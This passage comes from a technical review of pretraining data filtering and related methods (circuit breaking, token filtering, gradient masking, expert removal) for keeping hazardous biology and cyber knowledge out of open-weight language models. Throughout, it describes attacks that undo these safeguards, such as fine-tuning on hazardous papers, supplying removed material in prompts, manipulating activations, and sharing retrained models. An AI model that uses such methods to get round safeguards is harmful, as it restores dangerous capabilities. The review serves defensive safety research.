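The weak filter's apparent improvement in general performance is probably noise. Nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, and the unfiltered model scored 47.1% on that test in one of the study's tables and 51.9% in another. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some of that drop may come from the loss of the biology the filter removed, because MMLU includes virology and medical genetics. The team tested ordinary biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. It describes the effects on its general measures, including this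 one, as minor, but limits its claim of no net loss to subjects outside biology.

The four filters are hard to rank because their multiple-choice scores lie within 3 points of each other, and with 868 questions, sampling error alone can produce a difference that large. The strong filter removes more text for no clear gain, so a developer would have little reason to choose it based on these scores.

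Two features of the experiment limit how far the results carry over. First, the unfiltered model scored much lower than other models of its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open-weight model, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, or about 53% after correcting for guessing. Second, the filter's word list came from the same collection of papers as the questions, so the filter suited this test unusually well. A developer worried about a hazard with no such collection can expect a smaller drop in scores.

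### Retraining the released model

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, one of the best post-training safeguards then available, trains small add-on modules to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes a hazardous subject and to leave other activity alone. The team also tested a version trained against simulated tampering.

Before anyone changed the weights, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well. Scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions and with filtering on completion questions. Circuit breaking held up better against prompts that contained worked examples, while filtering held up better against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers.

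The team then trained the models further on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

In a harder test, the team trained the models on the hazardous WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and about 300 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier researchers could usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps, so EleutherAI puts the improvement in resistance at more than a factor of ten.

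This test was demanding in one respect, because the retraining text included the sources of the exam questions. The models learned less when the team instead retrained them on 80,000 of the most hazardous-looking documents that its filter had removed from mid-training. The team expects the gap to narrow if an attacker had everything the filter removed, and it chose not to publish the removed documents.

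EleutherAI counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the retrained model scores below the unfiltered one. In this respect the standard is low, because a model that recovered most of the lost knowledge would still pass. The team also says that attacks of this kind give only a lower bound on what a determined person could recover. In one of its tests, directly manipulating the model's internal activity raised multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. Completion scores did not rise in the same way, and the team suspects that the manipulation brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

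The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. It had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added these versions to mid-training. This slightly slowed retraining as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on most other measures the false papers had no effect or made the results worse. The team guesses that even wrong text about biology made the model more attuned to the subject and better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

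### The price of the missing data

Computing power is unlikely to stop an attacker. The retraining used 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the model's original training, and EleutherAI accepts that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. It defends filtering on the grounds that suitable text is hard to get. The makers of WMDP reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, so EleutherAI infers that a good retraining set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Truly hazardous text should be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP.

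The inference is plausible but loose. The $200,000 also paid for writing the benchmark's questions. The papers came from PubMed, an index of published biomedical research, so the expertise to select them probably cost more than the text itself. Language models can now do some of that selection, and the team itself used one to label web pages. Better filtering may even help attackers, since a classifier that finds hazardous papers for removal can also find them for someone who wants to train on them. The team admits that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the effect of training on it.

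One person with money and expertise could also remove this barrier for everyone by retraining a filtered model and posting the result, just as people already post copies of models stripped of their refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The cost of data protects against attackers who work alone and have little money, but only as long as nobody better equipped shares a retrained model.

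EleutherAI distinguishes tamper resistance from tamper robustness. It does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes that resistance will be enough against "data-scarce actors". Casper and colleagues say more generally that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only make the attacker's work burdensome.

The difficulty of restoring filtered knowledge depends on more than the filter. Glarou and Jaggi, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, confirmed that filtering resists retraining better than attempts to erase knowledge after training. They then combined filtering with active suppression. While training on the filtered corpus, they interleaved steps that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed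 more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered to reach the unfiltered model's accuracy at predicting medical papers.

If a similar ratio held for weapons-related biology, an attacker would need either a far larger collection of data or many more passes over a small one, which would make the argument from the cost of data much stronger. It is not known whether the ratio does hold there. Stronger suppression also makes the model worse at predicting the text its developer wanted to keep. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, this trade-off became more favourable as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models, although 1 billion parameters is still small.

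Models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text are a less reassuring case. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so the experiment shows that retraining can restore some ability but not how much of the filter's protection remained. *Deep Ignorance* avoids this problem by training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, but few developers of large models can afford to do this.

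### Reading instead of remembering

A model can use information it did not learn in training if the user supplies that information in the prompt. To test this, the team had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous WMDP papers. A filtered model scored close to chance when given only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also included the abstract.

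The test could overstate or understate how much a filtered model would help with real misuse. The prompt always included a passage containing the answer, so the model only had to read it. Someone planning real harm would have to find sources, judge which to trust and combine them, and a filtered model might be much less help with that. But the models tested were small and had not been trained to follow instructions or use tools. A more capable model would get more out of the same documents.

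EleutherAI gave two replies in 2025. The first, in a footnote to the original version of the study, was that a model adds little in such cases because anyone who can use a search tool could find and read the material without the model. The more of the attacker's difficulty lies in finding information, the stronger this reply is. It is persuasive if the model merely repeats a document, but weak if the model can explain the document, notice what is missing from it and carry out the next stage of the work.

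The second reply was to combine filtering with circuit breaking. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract, because the added modules disrupted its processing of the subject wherever the information came from. The combination also held up better than either method alone against most other attacks. But it failed, like every other defence in the study, when the team retrained the model and then gave it the abstracts. Anyone who downloads the weights can do both, so circuit breaking adds less to an open-weight model than to one users cannot change.

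A filtered model can still use the removed material if given access to it, which might be useful to developers of closed models. EleutherAI suggests they could train a model without dual-use biology, keep the removed material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for users they trust. A trusted vaccine researcher would lose little, while an anonymous user would get a model that knew less. This arrangement can't work for open-weight models, because anyone can run them and connect them to their own sources.

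### Working it out from ordinary science

Even without new text, a model might reconstruct missing knowledge from what it still has. For example, a model that has read nothing about bombs but understands chemistry might infer how one works. If so, a filter would also have to remove the chemistry or the general ability to reason, which would leave the model of little use.

The reply is stronger for some subjects than for others. Much of the biology in WMDP concerns the results of particular experiments, such as which changes to a virus researchers observed. Nobody can deduce such results from a textbook, because the organism could have behaved differently. EleutherAI makes the related point that such knowledge is precise and confined to a small share of documents. The near-chance scores on completion questions fit this account, but they are weak evidence against reconstruction because the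 models were small and the format didn't let them reason before answering.

Casper and colleagues treat this question as unresolved. They cite several studies in which language models inferred general facts from scattered evidence in their training data, and ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from documents that a filter had correctly let through. They also report that, in published results, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to build durable safeguards, while filtering out narrower scientific topics does not. One possible explanation is that a narrow filter leaves related text from which a model can recover much of the topic. If so, a developer can reduce this risk by filtering more widely, but the model would also lose more useful knowledge.

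Computer security is probably the hardest case for filtering. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attack and defence draw on closely related skills. Someone who understands how programs work can often find a flaw by reading the code and running tests, which give immediate results. A model that is good at ordinary programming could do the same even if its training data contained nothing about hacking. The results for biology are therefore weak evidence about whether a filter could keep a capable programming model from learning to attack systems.

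### Evidence from other models

Several studies have findings consistent with those of *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic's experiment used a different filter and found a smaller drop in hazardous knowledge. Around the same time, Lee and colleagues used filtered data to train models of up to 500 million parameters to imitate other models. EleutherAI reports that Lee's team reached similar conclusions about retraining, though they tested only up to 500 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites Rathi and Radford's finding that, among models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more in larger models.

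The main contrary result comes from gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found in 2025 that one implementation of filtering was ineffective for these models. Casper and colleagues suspect that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer carries it out, but developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

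Casper and colleagues point out that a filter's failure may show only at the end of a long training run, so a developer has little chance to find out by trial and error whether the filter works.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that his work on *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic about data filtering. The paper reported weaknesses, including that filtering fails when a user supplies the filtered information, but it presented filtering mainly as a success. In hindsight, he would have emphasized that filtering is not enough for models whose weights anyone can change. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

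He did not dispute the measurements, but he had changed his mind about how much an attacker gains from a model that can read. In the summer of 2025, when people mostly used language models as chatbots, he had thought that someone who already had a search tool or the relevant papers would get little extra from one. By autumn 2026 he was using AI agents around the clock to automate his own experiments, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program. By analogy, an attacker who could find and understand the papers alone might still gain a great deal from a model that did much of the remaining work.

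The analogy is better for some kinds of harm than for others. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error and try again without human help. That is why it speeds up O'Brien's research so much, and it would speed up an attack on a computer system for the same reason. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, and a model can only advise. The 2025 footnote may therefore be closer to the truth for biological weapons than for hacking. But an inexperienced person in a laboratory lacks the kind of advice a model can give about what to try next, so the footnote is no longer a safe basis for releasing a model.

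O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. He wants open-weight models that neither learn the target knowledge nor reason about it when a user supplies it, and he thinks this will take new science rather than more of the known techniques. Suppression during pre-training is meant to keep the model from learning the knowledge. Circuit breaking can keep it from reasoning about what a user supplies, but only until someone retrains the model.

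## Removing passages instead of whole documents

A textbook on infectious disease may have hundreds of useful pages and one paragraph that could help someone make a weapon. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the book or keep the paragraph. EleutherAI's classifier would discard the book, because it removes any document that contains a hazardous piece.

An invented corpus of 1,000 documents, each with 100 passages, illustrates how much the unit of removal matters. Ten documents are hazardous throughout, 100 contain five hazardous passages each, and 890 are harmless. One filter targets every document with any hazardous passage, another targets only documents that are hazardous throughout, and a third targets individual hazardous passages. Each filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for its target, and its errors are evenly spread.

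| Invented example | Documents with any hazard | Documents hazardous throughout | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous passages removed (of 1,500) | 1,350 | 905 | 1,350 |
| Harmless passages removed (of 98,500) | 9,440 | 985 | 985 |

The passage filter catches as many hazards as the strict document filter and removes no more harmless text than the lenient one. Its whole advantage comes from the 100 mixed documents. However, the assumption of equal quality favors the passage filter, because a classifier has less context in a passage than in a document.

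Mixed documents are common, at least in medicine. Rathi and Radford tested the filtering of single tokens on medical content, and their classifier found some in about 77% of educational web pages. In 37% of pages, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of pages, so at least 19% would have stayed in the training data despite being more than a tenth medical. In the flagged pages, only half the tokens were medical. Models can learn from fragments in mixed documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

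### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford tested their filter on medicine because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities, even without filtering. Public exams can measure a model's medical knowledge. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the filter should spare, much as a weapons filter should spare ordinary virology. They counted clinical information, human physiology and immunology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

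No existing dataset labels each token as medical or not, so the researchers made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The researchers took an autoencoder already built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe and sort its features, and kept 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, even weakly, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter".

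Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would be too expensive, so the researchers used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security. They therefore combined a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left. On web pages, the final 224-million-parameter version had an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a larger model that EleutherAI used for its filter.

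### Masking a token or replacing it

With loss masking, the training program does not adjust the weights when the token to be predicted is medical. The model is not trained to produce that token, but the token remains in the context used to predict the harmless text that follows, so the model may still learn something about its meaning. Replacement prevents this by substituting a blank placeholder for the medical token, and the program skips the adjustment there too. The drawback is that the model trains on sentences with missing words.

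The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with each method, as well as with document filtering and with no filter. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

Open-ended questions showed a clearer difference between the methods. Claude judged answers to common health questions, and token filtering made correct answers at least 10 times rarer. (The paper's text gives a factor of 10, and a figure caption gives up to 20.) Document filtering reduced correct answers less. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

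### What a compute slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford express the drop in medical ability as a compute slowdown. They plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical papers against training compute. They use this plot to find the smaller amount of compute, *B*, that an unfiltered model would need to match the medical loss of a filtered model trained with compute *C*. The slowdown is *C*/*B*. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was around 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token replacement.

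These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes, which are easier to picture, because compute grows with the square of model size when developers increase data in proportion. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 means that it does about as well as one with 22 million. But the smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, which corresponds to a slowdown of only about 900. The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the models trained, so its exact value deserves little weight.

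Loss on medical text also exaggerates the benefit of token filtering, because token filtering acts directly on that loss. The gap between token and document filtering was much smaller when the researchers retrained the largest filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. They compared each method with RMU, a well-known way to erase knowledge after training. An attacker needed 1.5 times as much text to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as much for loss masking and 13 times as much for token replacement. By this measure, token replacement was about 9 times as resistant as document filtering, compared with more than 200 times when measured by the slowdown. Some of the slowdown probably comes from unfamiliarity with medical vocabulary, which retraining quickly fixes.

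For both document and token filtering, the slowdown grew with model size. Filtered models' medical loss still fell as they grew, but more slowly than that of unfiltered models. A large enough filtered model could therefore still reach a dangerous level of ability, though it would need far more compute. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, whichever method the researchers had used.

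Filtering has to start early to be fully effective. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made loss masking about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the mid-training data, where there is much less text to check, will probably get a much weaker result.

### Learning from poor labels

Random labelling errors quickly weaken a filter, and a low threshold can make up for some of them but removes more text. Rathi and Radford also tested less precise labels. They had Claude label whole documents or sentences, gave each token the label of its document or sentence, and trained token classifiers on the result. These classifiers were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than the one trained on precise labels. The filters built on them also worked, although they fell further behind the filter built on precise labels as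 the models grew. A developer with labels only for whole documents, as EleutherAI had, could therefore still filter by token.

In another test, a very small model produced the labels used to train a larger one. The larger model became more accurate than the small one when both classified tokens, but less accurate when both classified documents. This favours token filtering for dangerous subjects, where expert labels are scarce.

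### What medicine leaves unproved

Filtering tokens instead of whole documents reduces the harmless text lost around each hazardous passage. But weapons-related biology is far rarer on the web than medicine, so most of what even an accurate classifier removes is still harmless.

Labels would also be harder to produce. The sparse autoencoder had hundreds of features for medicine, but Rathi and Radford warn that one built on a small model may lack suitable features for more difficult subjects. Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, but a hazardous passage might use the same words as the harmless passages around it and differ only in how it combines them, so a classifier trained to recognise a subject could easily miss it.

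Rarity alone doesn't seem to reverse the effect of scale. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. Together these amounted to only 1% as much text as the general data. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and filtering out the other three subjects. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on the missing subjects. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, and that only larger ones learn much that is specific to a field. However, their filter had an easy task, because they sorted text by its source and never had to find a hazardous passage on an ordinary web page.

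### Rewriting the passage

A developer can also have a language model rewrite hazardous text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored educational web pages for safety and used Llama 3.1 8B to turn unsafe text into text that explains the risks, producing over 100 billion tokens. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), passages rewritten this way describe why a behaviour is unsafe, when it is acceptable to discuss it in general terms, and how to steer towards something safer.

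False positives do less harm when the developer rewrites flagged pages instead of removing them. If the classifier flags a harmless page, the model still learns from the new version, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging. Hazardous pages that the classifier misses are as harmful as before because they enter training unchanged.

The main difficulty in rewriting text about weapons is deciding what to keep. *Safety Pretraining* aims to preserve the essential facts, which makes sense for a page whose harm lies in its attitude or advice. But in a paper on a dangerous virus, the facts themselves are the hazard. Rewriting the paper without them has much the same effect as deleting them but takes more compute, while changing them resembles EleutherAI's experiment with false biology, which did little good.

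Replacing passages takes a lot of compute because a model has to write every replacement. By the usual rules of thumb, generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7% of the compute EleutherAI used to train one of its models, or roughly eight times as much as its entire filtering pipeline used.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) keeps the harmful documents intact and uses a language model, guided by written principles, to add a reflection to each one and to an equal amount of harmless text. The harmful documents made up 5.5% of the training text, or 27.6 billion tokens. The new model is still trained on all the hazardous content, so the reflections can influence how it uses that knowledge but do not prevent it from learning the material.

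### Confining what the model learns

Another approach trains the model on hazardous text but concentrates what it learns there in a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and found that it worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant data. Through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

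The developer reserves a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject passes through the whole model, but the training program adjusts only the reserved parameters. For text confidently labelled as harmless, the program sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

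The method's main advantage over filtering is that it limits what the model learns from hazardous text the classifier misses. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters rather than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect. The leakage, as a share of the unlabelled text, also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

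Spanish is an easy case, because every unlabelled story closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier may miss an entire specialty, and text from that specialty might differ too much from the labelled text for its content to end up in the reserved parameters.

The team also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own imperfect topic classifier. For comparison, a weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. (A figure of 95% is a slowdown of 20, and 99% is a slowdown of 100.)

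| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. The filtered models did better on general subjects because extra general text replaced what the filters had removed. The 5% in the last column is the loss in training efficiency from the method, which the paper elsewhere gives as 6%. False positives still do harm, because whatever the model learns from mislabelled harmless text goes into the parameters that the developer deletes.

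Restoring the confined biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as with the strict filter and slightly more than the 85 million needed with the weak one. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be weak when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

A developer might want to keep the full model for trusted users and publish only the reduced one. This worked badly with the standard settings because the full model was poor at biology. Looser settings improved the full model but left more biology knowledge in the reduced one. Roland and colleagues designed their method to provide both full and reduced models, and gave each subject its own removable module. For five combinations of subjects, one training run replaced five runs on filtered data. Anyone publishing such a model has to delete the modules rather than just switch them off,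 because switching a module back on restores the ability.

The modular method also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half the training data labelled, an 800-million-parameter filtered model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. The modular version matched an ordinary model after 60%. But that slows learning of those subjects by a factor of only about 1.7, which is far too little to count as removing a dangerous ability.

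### Starting from a finished model

Those confinement methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to remove hazardous knowledge from existing open-weight models. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They copy the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, then continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and ordinary text is processed without them. Finally, they remove the copies.

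The original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, and the reduced model scored 32.4%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 78% and 10%. The MMLU score changed by less than 3 points. This model is much more capable than any in the other confinement experiments, and the test measures proxies for dangerous knowledge rather than Spanish or general biology.

Some hazardous knowledge still stays in the original parts of the model, so Jin and colleagues apply RMU lightly to suppress it. They report that 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the reduced model's score only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. But in their procedure the developer puts the hazardous experts back before this fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards, so new hazardous knowledge can collect in the experts, which are not released. Someone who downloads the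 reduced model would fine-tune it without those experts, possibly on hazardous papers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge they could restore.

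## What useful knowledge is lost

Filtering can make a model less useful in three ways. The model may lose general ability because it has less or worse text to learn from. It may get worse at legitimate work close to the hazard, such as vaccine research or testing software for flaws. Or it may learn less from particular communities and kinds of writing because their pages share words with hazardous ones. Developers tend to address all three concerns with the average score on general benchmarks, which is a poor measure of everything except general ability.

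### What an average can hide

General ability is the easiest to protect. EleutherAI replaced the text it removed, and its filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues against quality filters, whereas a weapons filter usually removes only a few percent of the text.

Losses of knowledge close to the hazard are much harder to see in an average score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, one of which is virology. Suppose a filter removes everything a model knows about virology, and its score there falls from 50% to the 25% expected from guessing. If every subject counts equally, the overall score falls by 25/57, or about 0.44 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary noise in such scores.

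Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a much larger gap of this kind. American and British government institutes tested it together in July 2026. Despite its strong general results, it scored only 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, according to NIST, the American standards agency. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

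The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's training data may have been filtered by accident. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so those outputs would contain little material of that kind. This explanation depends on the accusation being true, but it fits the pattern of scores.

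K3's gap was in a dangerous skill, so few people will regret it. A filter could leave an equally large gap in a useful skill, and general scores would not reveal that either. To find such a gap, a developer has to test useful work closely related to the hazard, at the level at which people do it. EleutherAI's school and college biology questions are more informative than an average score, but they can't show whether a model could still help a working virologist.

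### Whose text a word list removes

General benchmarks are even less likely to reveal that a filter has removed a particular community's writing, since almost all of their questions are in standard English and few concern that community. The best-known evidence of such removal comes from C4, the collection of web pages on which Longpre and colleagues later tested toxicity filters. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word from a list of a few hundred terms, mostly sexual or abusive. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what that rule had removed.

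When the researchers grouped a sample of the discarded pages by subject, they found that only about 31% were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were more likely than most to be removed. The researchers also used a classifier to guess each page's dialect. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White-aligned English. Dialect classifiers make many mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference between African American and White-aligned English.

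Pages in those two dialects made up well under 1% of the corpus. Losing nearly half of them left the total almost unchanged, so nobody could have found the problem from the size of the corpus or from general scores.

Later filters are more sophisticated but still have this problem. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use against harmful content. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data.

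Both audits concern offensive language, and there seems to be no comparable audit of a weapons filter, which would probably affect different people. Anthrax is a potential weapon and also a disease of cattle, so a list of dangerous organisms would catch advice to herders. Lassa fever is a regular public health problem in parts of West Africa, so the same list would catch far more Nigerian health reporting than Norwegian. A classifier that uses context should save many of these pages if its training examples included similar ones. EleutherAI's strong filter had no such classifier as a second check. Anyone with its word list and the corpus could count the removed pages by country and subject for much less than the cost of training a model.

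### Where attack and defence overlap

A filter that removes knowledge needed for legitimate work affects far more people in software than in biology. Programmers need to recognise exploitable flaws in their everyday work, because otherwise they will write insecure programs. In biology, only some specialists need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, and other biologists can do a great deal of useful work without that knowledge.

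*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* calls for research on whether a filter could remove offensive cyber skills without making a model worse at ordinary software engineering. O'Brien thought this would plausibly be difficult, but added that he had once thought the same about biology. A commenter on the post argued that language models are better at spotting insecure code than at building a working exploit, which takes many steps in the right order with little feedback along the way. If so, a filter might remove the ability to write exploits but leave the ability to find and fix flaws.

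Offensive and defensive knowledge overlap, because defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is real, to decide which flaws to repair first, and to check that a repair has worked. Models have also become much better at carrying out long sequences of steps since that exchange.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried such a filter on its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that, according to Moonshot, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related material in its general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The News'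 *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* likewise describes this content as having been included along with the other training material.

For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to The Indian Express, the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It may also have had a legal motive, since the week before, China had proposed banning the export of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting tools for finding vulnerabilities.

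Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model receives the program and a hint, and has three attempts to produce a working exploit. The table combines scores from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, with scores from a benchmark table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is an inference.

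| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All five scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to the decimal place given. Only about one score in 45 would fit by chance, so the test almost certainly has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. A multiple is less likely because with 42 tasks, for example, all five models would have had to solve an even number of tasks.

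The fall of 9.5 points means that the released model solved two fewer of the 21 tasks than the unfiltered version. If the removals had no effect and the two versions differed on only two tasks by chance, both differences would favour the unfiltered version one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter had any effect. The rise from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for its successor is much too large to be due to chance.

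Allowing three attempts per task may also make the filter's effect look smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would mean success on about 54% of single attempts, and 81.0% would mean about 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough correction. A harder test or many more tasks would give a better estimate of the effect.

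### Why the filter removed so little

Removing security material from the training data took away little of K3.1 Pro's new ability. The model solved 12 more tasks than K3 without the removals and 10 more with them, which suggests that the security material did not produce most of the gain. One explanation is that general training in coding and long tasks teaches most of what an attacker needs. The score of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, supports this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai deliberately added security data and rewarded the model for finding flaws, then delayed publishing the weights because the model had become so good at exploiting such flaws. Yet on Moonshot's test, GLM-5.3 solved five fewer tasks than K3.1 Pro did after Moonshot had removed such material. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

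The filter may also have been applied too late. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and reported removing data only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model had presumably already been trained on whatever K3's pre-training data contained about security. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering worked much less well when it was applied late. The filter may also have missed a lot of relevant text. No account of the release gives the filter's recall or the amount of text it removed, and without those figures nobody can tell whether the filter was weak or whether filtering can't prevent a model from learning this skill.

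### What K3.1 Pro lost

The released model is still good at coding. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents on realistic tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On the company's internal test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. It did less well on some other tests, such as Program Bench, where it scored 31.5% compared with 65.0% for Opus 5.5.

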